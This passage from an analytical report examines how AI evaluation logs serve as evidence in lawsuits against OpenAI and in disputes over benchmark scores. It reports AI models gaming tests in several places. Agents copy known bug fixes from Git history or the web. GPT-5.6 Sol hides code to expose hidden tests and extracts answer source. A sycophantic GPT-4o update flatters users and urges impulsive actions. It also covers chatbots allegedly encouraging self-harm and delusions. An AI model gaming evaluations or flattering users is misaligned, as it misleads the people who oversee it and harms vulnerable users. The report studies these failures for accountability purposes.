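Test records are much weaker evidence that a model caused a particular person's injury. Suppose a model gave a dangerous reply in 2% of simulated crisis conversations before an update and in 6% afterwards. If the update only added dangerous replies and real conversations resemble the simulated ones, the share of dangerous replies due to the update is

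(6 − 2)/6 ≈ 67%.

Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so this could help show that the update was responsible for a dangerous reply. It can't show that the reply caused the injury, which would take the person's own conversations and evidence about what would have happened without them. The shop's owner can show causation more easily, because the transcript records the commands used to break into the server.

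### Raine v. OpenAI and similar cases

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had released GPT-4o without adequate testing. Their lawyers told Time that OpenAI had spent a week on testing instead of months.

The family amended the complaint in October to rely on OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. The July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. Under the guidelines in place by May 2024, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage self-harm. According to the family's *News Alert* (2025), OpenAI weakened its safeguards twice before the death, which changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

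The guidelines are good evidence of how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, but to show how it actually behaved, the family would need transcripts of the same test conversations from before and after the change. The *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked the boy's decline and never stopped it. If so, records from those systems could show what the software detected about one user during live use, but not what OpenAI's staff learned before release.

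The family is also subject to discovery. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*, OpenAI requested a list of people who attended Raine's memorial service, which the family's lawyers called "intentional harassment". Plaintiffs who demand a company's test records can expect intrusive requests in return, particularly when the cause of a death is in dispute.

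Later complaints repeat the allegation about testing. Irwin's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) and Brooks's complaint of the same title (2025) concern users who say that ChatGPT fed their delusions, and both accuse OpenAI of intentionally curtailing safety testing. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) allege that the company compressed months of tests into one week. Both quote an employee as saying that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The quote is evidence of pressure to meet a date, but it doesn't show which tests OpenAI skipped or what the others found. Five complaints that repeat the same allegation aren't five independent pieces of evidence for it, but the evaluation logs could confirm or refute it.

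A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says they raise several unsettled questions, including whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability law doesn't cover services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, some claims could fail before anyone considers how well OpenAI tested the model.

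Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and separate lawsuits over the two deaths allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal suit to continue alongside the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes Seeborg's reasoning that whether the model caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's. The same test results might therefore support one claim better than the other, though the ruling made no finding about OpenAI's tests.

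In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Records of pre-release tests could show whether OpenAI knew that the model tended to encourage violence, but they can't be used to rebut this argument because they contain nothing about an individual user's plans.

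### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of how it weighed one set of pre-release results. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

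OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released a model update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

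In court, OpenAI could cite the good results as evidence that it acted reasonably, while a plaintiff could cite the testers' comments and the missing evaluation. If OpenAI had kept only the scores, the testers' warning would have been lost and the release would look better justified than it was. Testers' informal notes therefore belong in the archive with the automated logs.

The results also looked good partly because the tests measured the wrong thing. Users tend to like a model that agrees with them, so their approval in the A/B test could not show whether it agreed too much. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped cause the problem. More transcripts of the same tests might not have helped unless someone had checked them for sycophancy.

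Raine died 13 days before the rollout began, so records of this update can't show how the version he used behaved. They may show how OpenAI made release decisions at the time. The earlier discussions of sycophancy could matter more, depending on their dates.

### The ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The longest public dispute over an AI company's logs concerns customers' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced or competed with their work.

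In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve every log. But on 13 May, after the publishers argued that the company was deleting a significant number of conversations, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the duty in place in June. Willison notes that it ended, with some exceptions, on 9 October. The order never affected business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their prompts and answers, because OpenAI had no logs to preserve. If an outside evaluator tested a model under a non-logging guarantee, the developer would likewise have no log, and a court would have to get it from the evaluator.

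The two sides then argued over how much OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search those and hand over only the ones involving the publishers' work. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

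Stein upheld the order to produce all 20 million conversations in January 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that conversations without copied articles were still relevant to whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. The court accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect them.

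The customers whose conversations OpenAI had to produce are not parties to the lawsuit. Evaluation logs involve few such people, so a court has much less reason to limit disclosure of the logs on privacy grounds. But the argument for producing apparently irrelevant records applies to evaluation logs as well as customer conversations. A plaintiff who receives only the logs of three break-ins can't tell whether they happened in 400 runs or 40,000, and so can't tell how common they were.

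Redaction caused further delay. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version five weeks later. In March, she ordered it to produce another 88 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They could serve as a baseline for measuring the filter's effect.

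In July, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that, after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more, making them unsearchable. It also says that over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample disappeared while the preservation order was in force, so OpenAI had to substitute others. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell jurors that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

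### Project Giraffe

The same lawsuit includes a dispute over internal evaluations. OpenAI has described Project Giraffe as an effort to stop its models from inadvertently reproducing copyrighted works, according to a press report reposted by Currier. The publishers say the project's tools had already searched large sets of ChatGPT conversations for their articles when OpenAI was telling the court it had no practical way to do so.

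By the publishers' account, they first saw the project's name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. They identified some of its datasets in February 2025, and OpenAI produced part of the data that June. A company witness did not properly answer their questions about the project's records until April 2026, 22 months after they first saw the name. He answered them in a second interview, which Wang had ordered because the witness was poorly prepared for the first.

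A developer could reduce this delay by giving the plaintiff an index of its relevant evaluations early in the case, listing the date, model, purpose and log location for each. The index would reveal little about the results, and the plaintiff would no longer have to guess a code name.

The publishers also asked for evaluations that OpenAI ran after they sued, or at least for a privilege log listing them. Wang denied the request without prejudice, which means they can ask again. Evaluations run after a lawsuit begins are harder to classify, because a company may run the same test both to improve its product and to prepare its defence.

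Some of the evidence has since become public. In September 2026, a newly unsealed filing quoted OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. Evidence can also move between cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in May to produce testimony from its separate trial against Elon Musk. A developer that hands over test records under a protective order can't assume they will stay in that case.

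The court has not decided whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright. Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November.

### Official inquiries

A government investigator can issue a subpoena without waiting for a lawsuit, as Alabama's attorney general did after the attack on Hugging Face. A preservation demand, such as the one OpenAI received from fifteen states, keeps evidence from being lost but doesn't entitle a state to read it.

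The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand documents and written answers before accusing a company of anything. It normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it could obtain a developer's transcripts without the public finding out. A US Senate committee can issue a subpoena, but a letter from a single senator is only a request. Australian parliamentary committees can also order witnesses to produce documents, though they would struggle to enforce an order against a company whose logs and staff are in California.

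Investigators in an official inquiry can ask about a company's testing in general, while a plaintiff has to connect each request to a claim. Investigators should ask for the list of evaluations first, then for transcripts from specific runs. A request for "all safety testing" is likely to bring back summaries, or more text than the inquiry's staff could read. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and the risk of prosecution should deter individual employees more than a penalty their employer would pay.

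### Whether liability discourages record-keeping

Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep fewer records. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their dispute with OpenAI, which would have avoided much of this if it had never stored the conversations. Rule 37(e) doesn't remove this incentive, because it penalizes companies for losing records they had a duty to preserve but doesn't require them to create any.

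A developer that records nothing from its evaluations lacks the transcripts it needs to improve its models and to defend itself in court. It would also have to deliberately turn off the evaluation harness's automatic logging, and an engineer might later have to explain why under oath.

Liability is more likely to discourage people from writing down what they think of the logs. An employee who finds an alarming transcript may phone a colleague instead of leaving a comment, or the company may have its lawyers commission the analysis so that it can claim privilege. Investigators may then have the transcript but not the evidence that somebody understood it. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the comments people chose not to write. Companies sometimes publish damaging material anyway, as OpenAI did in its account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic did when it released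 the Mythos 5 transcript, but these cases don't show how often others stay quiet.

Sam Altman has suggested an "AI privilege" that would treat conversations with an AI like those with a lawyer or doctor. This would protect customers' chats, but there is no obvious reason to extend it to a company's test records, because testers aren't confiding in the model.

Under a 2005 US federal law, hospitals can report mistakes to patient safety organisations, and the analysis they prepare for those reports is generally privileged. The patient's original medical record is not privileged, so an injured patient can still use it in court. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's candid analysis of an incident if the developer sends it promptly to a government institute or an independent evaluator. Plaintiffs could still obtain the transcripts, settings, grades and testers' comments from before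 the incident.

Such a law would make some claims harder to prove. If a developer's staff wrote in a protected report that managers had ignored a warning, a victim would have to prove it from other records. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by withdrawing the protection from any developer that failed to preserve the underlying logs. They should also exclude documents written before the release decision from the protection, or companies could label every safety review as incident analysis.

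The law already protects companies that improve their tests after something goes wrong. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence. If OpenAI adds a sycophancy evaluation after withdrawing an update, for example, the new evaluation by itself shouldn't count as proof that the old process was negligent. The rule doesn't exclude the old test results, and a plaintiff may still use the later change for other purposes, such as showing that a better test was feasible if the company disputes it.

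## Settling disputed capability claims with logs

When a company publishes a high evaluation score and someone doubts that it reflects real ability, both sides look for evidence that could settle the dispute, usually without going to court. Stored transcripts sometimes contain that evidence, but in other cases someone has to run the model again.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Shortcuts such as looking up the answer make a score too high, and obstacles unrelated to ability make it too low. Kirgis and colleagues give several examples of low scores explained partly through logs. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% only by installing Python packages that the scaffold lacked. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance look 16% worse than it was.

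Their own study of τ-Bench Airline, in which half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty, shows how to find such problems in stored logs. Using runs from 13 models on the same simple scaffold, they first looked at tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger models failed relatively more often than weaker ones did, a sign that the task may be at fault. They then wrote a rubric and had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether failed runs should have passed. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

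In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. One task required a cabin upgrade, but the upgrade tool changed only the price.

The manual check was essential. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers judged 23 faulty, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which they judged 24 faulty. Relying on either model alone would have discarded at least nine sound tasks. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, and a separate manual review by Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

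Since removing the faulty half of the tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, the average on the faulty tasks must have been

2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%.

Tasks that no agent could reliably pass would likely produce a score this close to zero. However, the rubric covered only failed runs, so it could not reveal tasks whose graders accepted wrong answers. The corrected average may therefore be somewhat too high.

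The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer kept pressing it, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Agents that read the fix in advance

SWE-bench Verified is one of the most widely cited coding tests. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The agent receives the project's code from before the fix and a description of the bug. A high score is supposed to mean that a model can fix such bugs itself.

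In 2025, researchers reported that some agents had found the fixes in the task environment. The project's Git history still contained commits from after the bug was fixed, so an agent could search the history for the real fix and copy it. This counted as an ordinary pass in the score. Only the transcript showed the search and the agent's remark that later versions had already solved the problem.

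The benchmark's maintainers had read many transcripts without noticing the loophole, which they said only recent models had begun to exploit. They had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They fixed the environments and said few runs were affected, though their first search was brief and they had no automatic way to check old transcripts.

In November 2025, a member of the team compared every stored submission to SWE-bench Verified and a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite, with the original human fixes. SWE-bench (2025) reports that an average of 6.7% of the submitted fixes on Verified contained the human fix word for word, excluding a 2024 submission called Honeycomb, an outlier at 78.7%.

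The stored file of Honeycomb's answers suggests that what looked like clear cheating on SWE-bench was an upload error. The researcher found 2,236 answers in the file, although the test has only 500 tasks. Of the 500 answers that counted, 16 (3.2%) matched the human fix. Most likely, someone had uploaded the wrong file, which accidentally included the human fixes among the answers that didn't count. If SWE-bench had kept only the score and the suspicious match rate, Honeycomb would have had no way to answer the accusation.

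This scan is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show how often agents looked up the answer. It misses agents that read the fix and rewrite it, and it flags agents that find an obvious one-line fix independently. Transcripts are better evidence. Cursor, which sells AI coding software, reports on an audit of transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. In 57% of them, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history, so cleaning that history would not have prevented most of the lookups.

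A shortcut inflates a score only if it turns a failure into a pass, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%, and transcripts show that it read the fix in ten of those passes. Even if it would have failed all ten without the fix, its score would be 68%. Outsiders can't calculate this lower limit if the developer reports the score without transcripts, so they can't tell how much of the score to believe.

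### Three time horizons from the same runs

Even someone who has the transcripts must decide how to count a shortcut. Suppose four of the web-shop agent's seven passes came from the forgotten backup archive, and the rules treat this as cheating. The success rate is 30% if those runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluator discards them, because three of the remaining six runs passed.

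METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

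| Treatment of cheating | Web-shop success rate | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under that rule. Counting cheating as success would suggest that Sol could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

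Counting a loophole as a pass is reasonable if the question is whether a model could break into a server, since finding the loophole takes skill. It makes less sense for a software task, because a real customer doesn't have a hidden answer file for the agent to find. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It also probably overstates the model's ability, since cheating is likely to be more common on tasks the model can't solve honestly.

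METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR says OpenAI's review of the post did not change the conclusions, though OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information.

Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because METR published examples of the cheating rather than the full transcripts. They can't check whether METR classified borderline attempts fairly or missed any. An independent reader could check the full transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep the hidden tests secret. But nobody can tell from the transcripts how Sol would have done on those tasks without the loopholes. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the model again.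 METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

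The two models had taken the test under different conditions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, gives two sets of results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

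| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

The harness mattered much more than the reasoning effort. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, such as Astra doing better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. But Astra did at least 35 points better with the adapter at every setting, which is too large a difference to plausibly be due to chance.

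Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter is better for predicting what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own features turned on. The Next Web had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and its later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this to 62.7% against 7.8%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

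Logs helped people discover the importance of the harness, but ARC Prize staff first concluded from them that the models were at fault. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how staff used coding agents to analyse 160 replays and reasoning traces, then checked the findings by hand. In one game, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that objects moved as mirror images, but then kept switching between guesses about what kind of game it was playing.

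OpenAI later read some of Sol's attempts and also saw a model struggling to make progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings and reran Sol on the public games. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

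When a model keeps switching theories, it may be unable to stick to one, or the harness may keep deleting the theory. The transcript can look much the same in both cases, so it took a rerun to show how much the settings mattered. ARC Prize's staff also had an incomplete record because GPT-5.5 had not returned its reasoning in the official runs, so they had to study separate runs designed to make the model explain itself.

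OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the games it used are public, so others can repeat the test. ARC Prize's results for Astra later showed a similar effect on games that aren't public. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them and their cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The title's claim is still weak because it compares Sol's 38.3% on public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games.

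Some questions about Astra remain open because the records are private. ARC Prize publishes replays of Astra's moves in public games, but it can't see the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. Outsiders therefore know less about how Astra achieved the higher score than about how it achieved the lower one. Whether the result amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) couldn't be settled with logs, because it depends on the definition. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president saying Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

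Other figures in the same launch post are harder to check. According to The Next Web, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the post and found five changed metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. That may be true, but two Stanford researchers found that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. If OpenAI published item-level results for each version of the figure, readers could see whether the model's answers, the grading or the set of questions had changed.

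### The Llama 4 model that people voted for

On the LMArena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well there when it came out in April 2025. Critics then noticed that the entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and was not the model Meta had released for public download.

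LMArena had the full voting record. It published more than 2,000 comparisons and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the data included the prompts, both answers and the voters' choices. The experimental model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

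These records gave a plausible reason for the high score, but they couldn't show how the version of Llama 4 released for download would perform. LMArena had to test that version separately to find out, and it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

It was less clear whether Meta had cheated. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly, although Meta didn't say that the result didn't apply to the public model. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. LMArena updated its rules to reduce this kind of confusion. Its policy still lets developers test several unreleased variants, but the score of a model that later becomes public stays preliminary until enough new votes come in.

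The accusations soon spread to Meta's other benchmarks. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, says the team used different models for different benchmarks and that results were "fudged a little bit". Nobody can confirm this from LMArena's votes, which cover only one test. To check it, Meta would have to release logs that show exactly which model produced each published score.

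Arena (formerly LMArena) later released the full history of its published leaderboards, which anyone can use to check a ranking that a company claimed on a particular date. The history doesn't include individual votes or model variants that never appeared on a leaderboard.

### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified also had faulty tests, even though people had checked it earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and said that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

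OpenAI used past results to choose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate it found among them doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Developers that kept their results for each problem can recalculate old scores without the faulty ones.

Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its test of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier, down from the original 50. Stored results are enough to compute the new scores only for questions that haven't changed, as with METR's revised time horizons.

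Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* states that Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold for the test in February 2026 and uses only 484 of the 500 problems. A company's own score on all 500 is therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Better test design would have made it unnecessary to read logs to find many of the faults in τ-Bench. Before anyone ran an agent on the test, a careful reviewer could have spotted that an expected answer broke the airline's policy. Fixing a task also helps everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas each new set of transcripts needs a new review.

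Shortcuts are hard to prevent because designers can't anticipate all of them. SWE-bench's maintainers tried to remove the later Git history, but their code failed. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding company Poolside, lists this history as only the first of several shortcuts the company has encountered. Cursor describes a subtler problem, in which an agent tried to reproduce an old bug in the program jq. The test environment had been built after the bug was fixed, so the agent could have inferred that a solution already existed.

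Designers can avoid some of these leaks by writing new tasks instead of using old bugs from public projects. This costs more, and models may still find loopholes in the new tasks. Reading a sample of transcripts makes sense whenever a much stronger model is tested, because it may find loopholes that earlier models missed and that nobody has fixed.

### When a rerun is better than an old log

An independent rerun is often stronger evidence than a log from the company that made the claim, because the tester chooses the settings, keeps the records and doesn't have to trust anyone else's selection of results. Reruns settled the main question in the Llama 4 dispute and showed how the harness affected scores on ARC-AGI-3. For a claim about what a public model can do now, a rerun should normally come first.

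But a new run can't show what happened in an old one. If the original model passed 70% of the tasks, another 70% doesn't show that it passed honestly the first time. Rare behaviour may not recur either. If an agent uses a shortcut in 1% of runs, the chance that it won't do so in 100 new runs is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Reruns are sometimes impossible. The developer may have retired the model or never released the tested version, as with the experimental version of Llama 4. Testers can't exactly repeat a test on the live internet once the websites have changed. They may also lack the hidden questions, and sharing those with too many testers risks a leak.

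Cost can rule out a rerun even when the model and test are available. Running Astra once at each of the 12 settings in the table above cost about $359,000 at public prices. Every run exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's written policy. Few critics could afford to repeat these runs, and averaging several at each setting would multiply the cost.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that analysing logs is cheaper than running more tests, because a judging model reads each transcript only a few times, while an agent processes its growing history at every step. This is probably true of ordinary benchmarks, but not of an investigation as large as the one into the Hugging Face attack.

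Researchers can also use stored results to answer questions that nobody asked when the test took place. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR took fixes from Epoch AI's stored SWE-bench runs and paid maintainers of the software projects to review them. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes as a baseline. Kirgis and colleagues report that nearly half of the models' passing solutions would not have been merged, often because of poor code quality or failure to follow the project's standards.

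METR did not need to run the five models again. Anthropic had withdrawn one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from its public service the month before METR published its findings. A critic who thinks the maintainers were too strict can show the same fixes to other reviewers, which is a fairer check than asking a newer model to write new fixes.

It is often best to use the old logs to design a small rerun. Transcripts show which loopholes to close and which settings look suspicious. The tester can then make one change at a time and rerun only the affected tasks. OpenAI's published ARC-AGI-3 comparison changed two settings together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

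### How selected transcripts can mislead

Selected transcripts can prove that a model did something, but not how often it does it. A company could release a transcript of excellent work and leave out 50 failures, or a critic could publish the one embarrassing run. Even honest readers tend to pick dramatic examples.

LMArena's 2,000 comparisons give a good estimate of how often voters preferred the experimental Llama 4 only if LMArena chose them without regard to the result. Even if it did not, they are good examples of the model's style, because readers can see the long answers and emoticons.

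Since a random sample may miss the runs that matter most, the publisher should add a few transcripts that the critic chooses by task number. In the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, a critic would probably ask for transcripts of the long tasks where METR's treatment of cheating made the greatest difference. If METR could not release those without exposing its hidden tests, the independent reader could start with them.
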